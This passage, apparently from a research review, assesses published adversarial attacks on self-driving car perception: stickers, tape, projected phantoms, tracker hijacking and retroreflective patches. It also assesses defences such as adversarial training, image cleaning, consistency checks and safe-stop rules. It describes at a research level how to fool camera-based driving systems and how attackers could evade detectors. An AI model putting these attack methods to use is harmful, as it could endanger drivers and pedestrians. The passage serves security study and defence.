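Dropping detections at random probably makes the original attacks look weaker than they are. Real misses tend to cluster, because glare or an awkward angle lasts for many frames. If a detector misses a sign in 90% of frames because it fails completely on nine approaches out of ten, the chance of forty misses in a row is 90%, compared with 1.5% if the misses were independent.

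Ten runs per setting is also a small sample, so zero violations is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26%. The zeros recur across several attacks and speeds, which makes the finding stronger than ten runs alone would, but a rate of 10% means a violation in only one run.

The car's braking matters even more. The runs with no violations assumed hard braking. When Wang and colleagues limited braking to 3.4 metres per second squared at 35 mph, the original FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. Across six combinations of tracker and braking settings, the average violation rate was 18% for the original attack and 98% for the redesigned one. They don't report how often the gently braking car ran an unaltered sign. That car needed 36 metres to stop, and YOLO v5 found few ordinary signs that far away, so the attack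 may not have caused all of these violations.

The result for stop signs did not hold for pedestrians either, so existing attacks did not always fail once a tracker and planner were involved. The team digitally added an existing T-shirt pattern to video of people and fed the detection rates into the same simulation. The original pattern led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and a redesigned version in 82%.

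None of the detectors is newer than YOLO v5, from 2020. The team could not get the original code for any of the attacks, so they rebuilt RP2 and FTE and used sign images that the SIB researchers shared. Their version of Faster R-CNN may have differed from the one SIB was designed on, which could explain why SIB failed against it. The virtual car also relied only on its camera to find the sign, unlike a car that gets its stop lines from a map.

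### Moving an object instead of hiding it

An attacker can also exploit the tracker's memory, which Jia and colleagues call tracker hijacking. A patch on a parked car makes the detector place the car's box slightly to one side for at least one frame. The shift is small enough that the tracker still matches the box to the same object, but large enough to make the car appear to be moving sideways. By the time the detector recovers, the tracker's prediction has drifted too far to match the real car. The false object keeps moving until the tracker deletes it, and the tracker has to confirm the real car again.

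The team tested this digitally on 20 clips of ordinary driving, with YOLO v3 as the detector. The attack needed two or three consecutive frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded nearly every time, while hiding the object from the detector for three frames worked at most 25% of the time.

The long memory that defeats a hiding attack makes this one worse. With the recommended thresholds, a false car cutting into the lane lasts two seconds, long enough to cause hard braking. The opposite attack, which makes a car ahead appear to move out of the way, is less effective because the real car disappears from the list for only 0.2 seconds. A car at 30 mph travels less than 3 metres in that time.

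*ControlLoc* (2024) tested a related attack with Apollo driving a virtual car. The attack caused a collision or a needless emergency stop in 81.3% of runs on average, and neither happened without it. Making an object appear to move into the car's path worked more often (91.3%) than making one appear to move out (71.3%). As in the stop-sign study, the researchers measured the attack's effect in physical tests and fed it into the simulator, so Apollo was not reacting to live images of the patch.

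A fixed pattern can create false movement. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, designed camouflage for a vehicle that shifts its detected position further in each frame as the viewing angle changes. They added it digitally to recorded drives and ran the results through two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software. The average shift was only 12 centimetres in the first frame and 52 in the third, but it made the planner brake at 3 metres per second squared or more in 55% of cases with one set and 62% with the other.

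Their highest figure, 87.5%, is seven of eight scenes, and the team designed the camouflage on those same scenes. The camouflage also barely transferred to a detector it was not designed for, where the largest final shift was 13 centimetres. The drives were recordings, so the car's braking could not change what the camera captured next.

Attackers can also overwhelm a tracker with false objects. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) altered camera images in CARLA to create many false objects. With YOLO v3, four trackers' scores on a combined measure of detection and tracking fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. In the worst case, the trackers made nearly nine errors for every real object. The attack changed the whole image digitally, and the researchers didn't measure its effect on driving. They also tried a single reusable alteration, which mostly produced false birds with YOLO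 v3 and false chairs with YOLO v4. A system that tracks only vehicles would often filter these out.

### Complete driving agents in CARLA

Researchers can use simulators such as CARLA to drive a virtual car past an attack, but they don't always do so. Zhu and colleagues placed their AdvAD patches on virtual trucks in CARLA, then only ran detectors on the images. *AD²* describes research on end-to-end driving under attack as very limited in settings where the car's movements affect what it sees next.

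Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*. They tested three complete driving programs, or agents, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, without changing their code. TCP and NEAT each use a learned model to predict points along a path, which a conventional controller converts into steering and speed. Rails predicts the driving commands directly. The attacker knew the weights of the learned model but had no access to the other software.

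The team designed patches to make the car either stop or leave its lane. A stopping patch on a straight road halted all three agents, and TCP stopped in all three repeated trials. The car did not stop for a patch of random noise or for one designed without allowing for the simulator's lighting.

Steering attacks on the driving agents TCP and NEAT failed. The patches changed the direction the models predicted, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Both agents have a rule that compares the predicted path with the next GPS point on the route. If the two differ too much, the agent steers towards the GPS point instead. The cars stayed in their lanes even in a test that replaced the model's prediction with a constant left turn.

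With this rule switched off, the patch pushed TCP out of its lane. NEAT still followed the bend, probably because of how its controller converts the path into steering. The team calculated that TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the virtual town.

The steering result agrees with the 2023 stop-sign finding, because the attack fooled the model but failed against software that the attack's designers had not considered. The stopping result does not agree with it, because those patches worked even though the attacker knew nothing about the rest of the agent. The three agents had no separate tracker for the attack to outlast, and their GPS rules corrected the car's direction but not an unnecessary stop. A stop may also help to sustain itself, because the halted car's camera keeps recording the patch from the same position.

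These tests covered only two locations in one virtual town. The team also turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches because daylight bleached their colours, but a printed patch would be exposed to real lighting.

*Beyond Crash*, by contrast, reports a high success rate in diverting TCP with JackZebra. JackZebra keeps adjusting its display as the car moves, while Wong and colleagues used one fixed patch at each location. This could explain the different results, but confirming it would require testing both attacks on the same version of TCP with the same GPS rule active.

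### Hardware tests in 2026

Small research vehicles have even less software between the model and the wheels. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, took their measurements on a Yahboom X3, a small wheeled robot that follows a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A neural network picks a point on the road ahead, and a simple controller steers towards it. Each trial had 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack, with ten trials per attack. The table gives the average change in steering, in the robot's own units, and the drop in the number of images processed per second:

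| Attack | Change in steering | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | none |
| False lane lines projected onto the track | 0.274 | none |
| Image altered in one step | 0.272 | 21% |
| Image altered in ten steps | 0.419 | 69% |
| Delayed images | 0.067 | 75% |

The ten-step attack ran on the robot's own computer and slowed the computer severely, so some of the steering error could have come from out-of-date images. But delaying the images had little effect on steering, so the altered pixels probably caused most of the error.

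Only the projected lines were a physical attack on the scene. In the other attacks, the attacker had already broken into the robot's software. The projection test shows that a false scene can change the steering of a real moving vehicle when no other software corrects the model. The test doesn't give a system-level success rate, because the team did not measure whether the robot left the track or hit anything.

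In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a full-size Audi Q8 running Autoware and tested three learned models that predict the car's path from 97 numbers, including its speed, its position in the lane and the positions of nearby road users. The attack altered these numbers directly, without interfering with the sensors. It moved the end of the predicted path by up to about 8 metres, compared with a normal error below 0.08.

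The attack could change each number by up to 0.05, whatever the number represented. For a position in metres, that is 5 centimetres. For lane curvature, in the usual units, it could turn a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres, so some of the changes were large. The models ran live in the moving Audi but never controlled it, so the experiment measured errors in the predicted path without testing whether the car would have followed it.

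## Tests on cars that people can buy

Researchers who test a production car usually can't switch off its tracker or read its detector's output, as they can in a simulator, so they have to judge an attack by the car's behavior or its dashboard display. These tests directly test the argument's fifth premise, that an attack also works on vehicles in use. But each one covers a single version of a product, which the maker may have changed since.

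### Stickers, tape and projected pictures

In 2019, Keen Security Lab, a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, reported using stickers to steer a Tesla Model S into the oncoming lane. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* describes a car with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. In a hiding attack, the team's patches removed a lane line from the car's display, but the team thought the patches were so conspicuous that any driver would notice them. They suspected that the software tolerated incomplete lane lines because Tesla had trained it on many broken and covered ones. The team used this tolerance in an appearing attack. At a junction, the car treated a few small stickers as the continuation of its lane and followed them to the wrong side of the road.

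The team gives no success rate for this manoeuvre. To design their attacks, they broke into the car's computer, where they could feed in altered images and read the results, but the finished stickers work without this access.

According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla replied that the stickers were not a real-world concern because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, praised the research in a public post (The Register, 2019). Tesla's 2018.24 software fixed the vulnerability that had let the team into the computer, but Tesla mentioned no change to lane detection in its reply. Tesla has since moved its Full Self-Driving software to a single neural network, so the 2019 result is weak evidence about a Tesla running that software today.

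A year later, the security company McAfee made a Tesla speed up by putting a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) covers a Model S and a Model X from 2016, both with Tesla's hardware pack 1 and a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera. The team started with four stickers designed on its own sign classifier, then removed stickers to see when the attack would stop working. One piece of tape was enough to make the camera classify the sign as 85 mph. The car then began to accelerate when the driver engaged cruise control with a double tap of the lever. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but according to McAfee, the driver braked well before the car reached 85.

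Both companies thanked McAfee, but neither had plans to change the cameras already on the road. Mobileye said that its newer cameras could handle such signs. McAfee tried a 2020 vehicle with the latest version of the camera and could not fool it, though the team called this testing very limited. By then, new Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras. Mobileye also argued that autonomous vehicles would check the camera against other data, such as crowdsourced maps, rather than rely on sensing alone (Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020)).

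The third demonstration used ordinary pictures of people and signs instead of adversarial patterns. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed these pictures, which they called phantoms, to driver-assistance systems. A Tesla Model X with hardware 2.5 braked from 18 mph to 14 mph for a pedestrian projected onto the road. In a test with hardware 3, the team inserted a stop sign into half a second of an advertisement and played it on a television screen, and the car stopped in the middle of the road. They also got the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver but doesn't control the car, to report false speed limits.

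The Tesla carried radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a projected pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues believe Tesla chose to trust the camera whenever the sensors disagreed. This rule makes it harder to hide real obstacles but easier to create false ones (see the section on fused sensors).

Mobileye told the researchers that it saw no flaw in its product because the system had detected an image of a street sign, which was good enough. Tesla declined to comment on some early tests because the team had switched on an experimental stop-sign feature, and Tesla later removed that code (Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*). The team left the feature out of their paper and said that it had played no part in the braking for the pedestrian. After the advertisement test, Tesla answered that Autopilot is only for attentive drivers who are prepared to take over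 (*Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article reprinted by Ben-Gurion University).

These demonstrations showed that an altered scene can make a production car accelerate, brake or change lanes. They covered one carmaker and one camera supplier, so they could not show how common the weakness is.

### Four cars on a rooftop

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which Wang, Xie and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2025, measures how well published sticker and poster attacks work on commercial sign recognition. Researchers had previously tried only two of these attacks on commercial systems, each on a single model of car.

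The team borrowed or rented four of these five cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't reveal which four they tested or which car gave which result. They call the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

The team chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between academic detectors: RP2, SIB and FTE, the same three used in the simulated stop-sign tests. Nobody had released the code, so the team rebuilt all three. On the models used in the original papers, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% as published), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%). Flaws in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

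The team designed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and for two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph limit. Matching these to the signs that each car recognises gives 30 combinations. The procedure was the same for each:

1. Place the altered sign on the roof of an empty car park, on a sunny afternoon.
2. Start about 50 metres away, beyond the distance at which the car detects an ordinary sign, and drive past at 5 mph.
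3. Check the dashboard. The attack succeeds if a stop sign has not appeared before the car passes it, or if a speed limit has not appeared as the car passes.
4. Repeat until there are three runs.

The cars displayed every unaltered sign in every run. Two of the 30 attack combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67% (6 of 90 runs).

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
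|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 |

Part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% comes from differences in how the tests measured success. Earlier papers generally measured component-level success, frame by frame. On the cars, a single stretch of good detection could be enough to display the sign on the dashboard and defeat the attack.

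Surprisingly, success against academic detectors did not predict which attack would work on a car. FTE had by far the best transfer rate, and its designers had reported fooling an unnamed production car, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2, which had the worst transfer rate, worked once.

Both successes were against C2's stop-sign recognition. RP2 worked when the team designed it on Faster R-CNN but not on YOLO v5, while SIB worked when designed on YOLO v5 but not on Faster R-CNN. An attacker could not have known this in advance, but anyone with access to a C2 could have found out in an afternoon, since the team's testing took a little over two hours per car.

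### How a car keeps a sign in memory

To investigate the failures, the team parked each car and showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds. They removed the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the cars kept the sign in memory every time, but C1 never did. In those three cars, a stop sign stayed on the dashboard until the car passed the empty spot, while a speed limit appeared when the car got there.

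These cars used spatial memorization, keeping a detected sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took. A tracker, by contrast, typically keeps an undetected object for three seconds at most.

A hiding attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could store the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. Suppose that a car has ten independent chances to store a sign as it approaches. If an attack hides the sign with a probability of 90% at each chance, it succeeds overall with a probability of

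$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$$

If another attack invents a sign with a probability of only 10% at each chance, it succeeds overall with a probability of

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$$

Judged on single chances, the hiding attack looks nine times as strong. On a whole approach, the appearing attack succeeds nearly twice as often.

Wang, Xie and colleagues built two measures on this reasoning, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

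$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n}\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-g_i)^{m/n}\qquad m=\frac{d}{vt}$$

The approach to the sign has *n* distance bands of equal length. In band *i*, the hiding attack succeeds in a share *f<sub>i</sub>* of frames, and the appearing attack in a share *g<sub>i</sub>*. The number of chances, *m*, depends on the distance *d* at which the detector normally finds the sign, the car's speed *v*, and the time *t* the car needs to store a sign.

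The team then printed stop signs, tested them outdoors on academic detectors at distances of up to 30 metres, and applied SysHA to the results. The "full knowledge" columns cover patterns that the attacker designed on the target detector itself. The "transferred" columns give averages over six other detectors.

| Attack | Full knowledge: weakest band | Full knowledge: average of all bands | Full knowledge: SysHA | Transferred: average of all bands | Transferred: SysHA |
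|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 10.0% | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 56.6% | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 3.1% | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

FTE scores badly with full knowledge because it hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, and success at other distances can't make up for that. Oddly, RP2 and FTE score higher after transfer than with full knowledge, probably because of averaging. An attack that hides the sign from one detector in six for the whole approach, and never from the other five, has an average SysHA of about 17%.

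The scores also depend heavily on *t*. The memory tests showed only that one second is long enough, so the team averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to 1 second, and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. At 30 mph, RP2's full-knowledge score is about 15% if the car needs one second to store a sign and about 2% if it needs half a second. The formula also assumes that success in one stretch of road is independent of success in the next. As in the simulated stop-sign tests, this probably makes hiding attacks look weaker than they are.

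The new measures can reverse a comparison between attacks. With full knowledge, SIB's hiding version fooled the detector in about three times as many frames as its appearing version, but the hiding version's SysHA was 45.1%, while the appearing version's SysAA was 87.6%. After transfer, SysHA was 12.4% and SysAA was 64.2%.

Refining a fake sign may also bring an attacker little benefit. SIB's designers had proposed a nested pattern, with one part for long distances and another for short ones. When Wang, Xie and colleagues added it to an RP2 fake sign, the average success rate per frame rose from below 70% to above 80%, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version already succeeded at least once on almost every approach.

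The team did not try appearing attacks on their four cars. Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) had already tried one on a Tesla Model 3 in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, using printed pictures from AI image generators. The car detected 73% of them as stop signs. This fits the prediction that it is easier to make a car detect a false sign than to hide a real one, although the detection rate doesn't show how often the car would have braked.

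### What memory does not explain

If spatial memorization were the main reason for the failures, C1 should have been the easiest car to fool. The results on the cars show a different pattern:

| Car | Sign | Spatial memorization | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
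| C4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

C1 has no spatial memorization and resisted every attack, most likely because the patterns did not transfer to its detector. An ordinary tracker may also have helped by retaining the sign when the detector briefly missed it. C2 has spatial memorization but was the only car that any attack fooled. RP2 and SIB must have hidden the stop sign almost continuously throughout the approach to overcome that memorization. Memorization also can't explain why C2's speed-limit recognition resisted all six attacks when its stop-sign recognition did not, because C2 memorizes both signs.

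Memory may still account for some of the failures on C2, C3 and C4. The dashboard shows only the final result, so a pattern that never fooled the detector looks the same as one that fooled it for most of the approach and then failed for a second. Telling them apart would require the detector's output, which only the manufacturers can access.

Wang, Xie and colleagues call spatial memorization one potential major factor and leave the causes of C2's weakness to later work. They suggest that a manufacturer may set its detector to avoid false alarms, may take years to adopt newer models, or may tune detection differently for different signs. They also see the similarity between the average transferred SysHA (12.6%) and the success rate on the cars (6.67%), both low, as support for their account. This support is weak because SysHA assumes speeds of 25 to 35 mph and a target with memory, while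 the cars drove at 5 mph and one of them had no memory.

### What the rooftop tests allow

The low speed gives the car more time to detect and store the sign. A car takes over 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign at 5 mph, but less than 2 seconds at 35 mph. If the car needs one second to store the sign, it has about 13 chances at 5 mph and only 2 at 35 mph. By the study's formula, an attack with a 90% success rate at each chance would succeed on 24% of approaches at 5 mph and on 82% at 35 mph. Some of the attacks that failed on the roof might therefore work at ordinary road speeds against a car with spatial memorization.

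Three runs per combination is also very few. An attack that failed all three times could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, and one that succeeded all three times could have a rate as low as 37%. The overall pattern is more certain, because the attacks failed in all 72 runs outside C2's stop-sign recognition. If the runs were independent, the average success rate of those attacks under these conditions is below about 4%. The researchers expected that a few more runs would not have changed such uniform results. Thirty runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours, and the sunlight would have changed too much for a fair comparison.

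The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it counts every car sold by all five brands on the list, as if every model from a brand used the same system. The team tested only four cars, each a different model, and none from one of the five brands.

The tests measured what the cars displayed to the driver, and no car had to brake. If C2's dashboard fails to show a stop sign, the driver can still see the real one beside the road. In 2020, McAfee gave up on stop signs for its own attack because cars did not yet brake for them automatically. Some cars now do, including Teslas with Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, so hiding a sign from them could matter much more.

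Testing on a car park roof also meant that the car could not use a map to find the sign, since maps don't list temporary signs. This helped isolate the camera's role, but on a real road a map might have revealed the hidden sign.

The tests on the four cars covered only hiding attacks. McAfee's tape instead caused the camera to misclassify a sign that it still detected. The effect of memory on such an attack depends on which reading the car keeps. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, an attack on a speed limit has to work close to the sign. If the first reading stands, the attack has to work at the far end of the approach, where the sign is small in the image. Outsiders don't know which design the cars use.

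### After dark, and on robotaxis

Later research extended these tests to night-time. For *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) made patches from retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source. The pattern is hard to notice until the target car's headlights strike it. The attack succeeded at least 93.4% of the time in moving tests at 35 metres, and 60% of the time against a commercial sign-recognition system in a moving car.

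Tsuruoka and colleagues used a different attack on different systems from the rooftop study, so their 60%, though far above that study's 6.67%, doesn't show that production cars have become easier to fool. The rooftop study also ran only in bright sunshine, when a patch that depends on headlights would have had little effect. Together, the results suggest that a car's resistance to printed stickers by day is a poor guide to its resistance at night.

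None of these tests involved a robotaxi in service. Researchers can rent a family car and test it repeatedly on a private site, but they can't do that as robotaxi passengers, and an experiment on a public street would put other people at risk. The closest evidence comes from coning, in which the car perceives its surroundings correctly, and from the roadside laser study, in which a human drove the car in the 60 km/h runs.

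In 2020, Charlie Miller, then a security lead at the robotaxi company Cruise, said that phantoms would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars, because lidar measures distance and is unaffected by the picture on a billboard (Ben-Gurion University). His argument is convincing for a pedestrian projected onto the road, where the lidar would detect only flat ground, but less so for a stop sign on a screen. A real stop sign is also a flat panel, so the car would need the size of the surface, its position or a map to tell them apart.

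Nassi replied that a car that ignores whatever its other sensors can't confirm will probably have some accidents. Miller answered that cars with lidar had solved this problem. He had worked on the security of such cars at several companies and may well be right, but the Ben-Gurion team didn't test any cars with lidar. Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin relied on cameras alone, so his argument doesn't apply to those cars.

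The published tests described so far leave several questions open:

- Can a patch make a production car drive through a stop sign at 25 to 35 mph, when the car would otherwise have braked for it?
- Do hiding attacks designed around braking distance, which worked on a simulated car, also work on a closed commercial system?
- Can a written sign change the path of a production car that uses a language model?
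- Can a laser, or an object designed to fool several sensors, cause a collision with a robotaxi that combines lidar, cameras and radar?
- How often would a robotaxi stop for a projected pedestrian or a stop sign in an advertisement?

Manufacturers and robotaxi companies can run all of these tests on their own vehicles and may already have run some, but outsiders can't count unpublished results as evidence for or against the fifth premise.

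## Defences and who must provide them

Outsiders can find weaknesses in a car's software, but usually only the manufacturer and its suppliers can fix them. These companies can train models to resist attacks, clean up camera images, check one source of information against another, or stop the car when something looks wrong. Cars are rarely under attack, however, and each of these defences can make them worse at ordinary driving.

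### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with the correct answers, to the data that a model learns from. In its full form, the developer looks for the weights *θ* that do best against the worst change an attacker could make:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

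Here *x* is an image, *y* is the correct answer, *δ* is the attacker's change, *ε* limits its size, and the loss *L* measures the error of the model *f*. The training is slow because it has to repeat the attacker's search every time the weights change.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a form of adversarial training that needs less computation and uses a fixed set of attacked images. They retrained YOLOv8, which they used to detect stop signs, and openpilot's driving model, which estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. Their strongest attack on the distance estimate, Auto-PGD, adjusts the pixels around that vehicle over many steps. When the vehicle was within 20 metres, the attack increased the estimated distance by 34.45 metres on average, so a car might not brake for it. Retraining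 on a mixture of four attacks reduced the error to 5.84 metres.

Training on only one attack could make a detector less reliable against another. The team trained a detector on RP2 stickers and then tested it with FGSM, an attack that alters the whole image in one step. This detector found 60% of the stop signs, about the same as the original detector's 61%, but only 67% of the signs it reported were real, down from 90%. A detector trained on the mixture found 95% of the signs, and 98% of its reports were correct.

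The mixture caused a different problem in the distance model. When the team added random noise to images of vehicles 60 to 80 metres away, the retrained model placed them 43.04 metres too close on average, while the original model's average error was 0.14 metres. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training improved the model at close range but worsened it at long range. This can't be the whole explanation, because the retrained model's long-range error was under 1.5 metres for each of the three stronger attacks. A car relying on the retrained model's estimate might brake hard for traffic that was still far away.

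The training and test images came from the same ready-made sets, so nobody tested the retrained models against attacks redesigned to defeat them, which a real attacker would use. The attacks were also digital, so a model that resists them may still fail against a printed patch.

### Cleaning the image

Developers can also try to remove an attack before the image reaches the model. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which smooths out fine patterns but keeps edges. Randomisation resizes the image, pads it or adds noise at random to disrupt a finely tuned pattern. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many AI image generators, can rebuild the image as a plausible photograph without the attacker's changes.

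The table gives the average error in openpilot's distance estimate, in metres. A positive number means the vehicle ahead seems farther away than it is, and a negative number means it seems closer.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | Auto-PGD, 60–80 m | Random noise, 60–80 m | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.49 | 0.14 | None |
| Training on four attacks | 5.84 | 1.47 | −43.04 | None |
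| Median blurring | 25.57 | 2.20 | −1.89 | About 20 milliseconds |
| Randomisation | 5.04 | −21.25 | −24.18 | About 20 milliseconds |
| Diffusion model | 4.98 | −3.77 | −5.27 | 1 to 2 seconds |

The diffusion model gave the most balanced results but is far too slow. A car at 30 mph travels 13 to 27 metres while the model cleans one image. Randomisation is fast enough, but it made distant vehicles seem more than 20 metres too close even when the only disturbance was harmless noise.

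An attacker who knows how images are cleaned can account for this when searching for a pattern. For example, expectation over transformation averages over many possible changes to an image, which can include random resizing. Simple attacks may not need this. The strip of black tape that made a Tesla misread a speed limit has no fine detail for a blur to remove.

### Checking one view against another

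A consistency check tests whether images agree with each other or with other data the car has. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents one for end-to-end driving models. Its network takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. One part compares the cameras with each other, another compares the two moments, and the network then labels the input as normal or as one of three kinds of attack.

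The team simulated three attacks in CARLA. The first was blur, which an attacker can cause by using sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser. The second was coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, and the third was false objects added digitally. Blurring every frame cut the driving score of one agent, TransFuser, from 100 to 0.13. The score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

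The detector correctly labelled all 4,450 test samples, which came from a different route from the training data, and each check took 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics processor. However, it had been trained on the same three attacks used in the test. The team also tried a method that looks for anything unlike normal images, without learning what the attacks look like, but it clearly distinguished only the blur.

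A printed patch would be a harder test because it is a real object in the scene. Every camera with a view of it records the same pattern, which moves from frame to frame as a real sign would. The images are therefore consistent even though the model's interpretation of them is wrong.

Other checks compare the interpretation with physics. If the vehicle ahead seems to jump 34 metres between two frames a twentieth of a second apart, it would have to be moving at nearly 700 metres per second, so the software can reject the estimate. A patient attacker can increase the error gradually. If the software accepts any relative acceleration up to *a*, the time needed to build up an error *e* is

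$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2e}{a}}$$

With an acceleration limit of 10 metres per second squared, about as hard as a good car can brake, an error of 34 metres takes 2.6 seconds to build up. CAP-Attack, one of the attacks that Chen and colleagues tested, already adjusts its pattern from frame to frame, though it needs access to the camera feed to do so.

A map can reveal that a stop sign is missing or that one has appeared where none should be. This works only if the map is current, and an attacker can evade this check by imitating a temporary sign, which no map would list. A map also can't confirm whether a pedestrian is in the road, so the car needs other sensors for that, with the limits already described for sensor fusion and lidar pulse fingerprinting.

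### An attacker who knows about the detector

The AD² tests left out attackers who know about the detector. Such an attacker could search for a pattern *p* that misleads the car and avoids the alarm at the same time:

$$\min_{p}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{drive}}(p)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{alarm}}(p)$$

The first term falls as the car's response approaches what the attacker wants, and the second falls as the detector becomes less likely to flag the attack. The weight *λ* sets the balance between them. A test that leaves out the second term measures how well the detector catches attackers who aren't trying to hide. Sahu and colleagues themselves cite a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples.

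They argue that such an attack would be difficult because it would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, and roads have a lot of background interference. This is reasonable for those two attacks, but it doesn't apply to patches, which an attacker can perfect on a computer before printing. Wu and colleagues did test AdROD against an attacker who knew how it worked, and this knowledge helped the attacker only a little. That result is better evidence for a defence than a perfect score against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

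*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that could make broader tests easier. It offers 23 digital and 10 physical attacks and links a simulator to real vehicles, including five commercial models. It can also record each time a human driver takes over, which would help show how an attack or a defence affects driving. The paper gives no results for any defence.

### False alarms in a car that brakes

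A spam filter that makes a mistake hides an email, but a car that brakes on a false alarm may cause a crash. If the detector runs *r* times per second and wrongly flags a share *α* of normal images, then

$$\text{false alarms per hour}=3600\,r\,\alpha$$

CyberDet, an older detector that Sahu and colleagues used for comparison, correctly classified 98.1% of all samples but flagged 2.5% of the normal ones. At 20 checks per second, that rate would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average.

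AD² flagged none of its 1,780 normal samples, but a car running 20 checks per second would do that many in 89 seconds. If the samples were independent, this result would still be compatible with a false alarm rate of 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour.

A car could wait for three alarms in a row before it acts. If errors at that rate were independent, it would brake needlessly about once in 3,000 hours, but real errors cluster, as missed detections do. An attacker could also evade the rule by blurring only one frame in eleven, about twice a second, which would never set off two alarms in a row. When the team did this, TransFuser's score still fell from 100 to 36. Acting on any three alarms within two seconds would catch this attack, but would raise false alarms to roughly one every four hours.

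### Stopping safely, and being made to stop

Sahu and colleagues suggest that once a car detects an attack, it should hand control to a simple backup program that stops or parks it, but they leave this to future work. Their tests include Interfuser, an agent with a built-in safety controller. With strong false objects in every frame, Interfuser scored 50, while TransFuser scored 5.4. Under continuous blur, Interfuser scored only 1.5.

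Without any attack, the controller's caution made Interfuser drive slowly and stop needlessly, so it ran out of time after completing only 74% of the route. It finished the route in several of the runs under attack, which suggests that results from a single route vary a good deal by chance.

Under rules adopted in 2026, a car that relies on a human to take over will have to bring itself to a controlled, safe state if that person doesn't respond, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT.

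An attacker can exploit this protection by setting off the alarm to force a safe stop, which is easier than making the driving model choose a particular manoeuvre. A more reliable detector also makes this attack more reliable. If AD² worked as well on the road as in the simulator, and the car stopped at every alarm, anyone who could blur the camera could stop the car. Semantic denial of service also exploits a car's cautious behaviour, but here that behaviour is part of the defence.

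A gentler response would limit the damage. The car could slow down, rely on the sensors that still agree, and leave the traffic lane before it stops. It could also ask a remote human for help, but an attack on many cars at once could produce more requests than the staff can answer.

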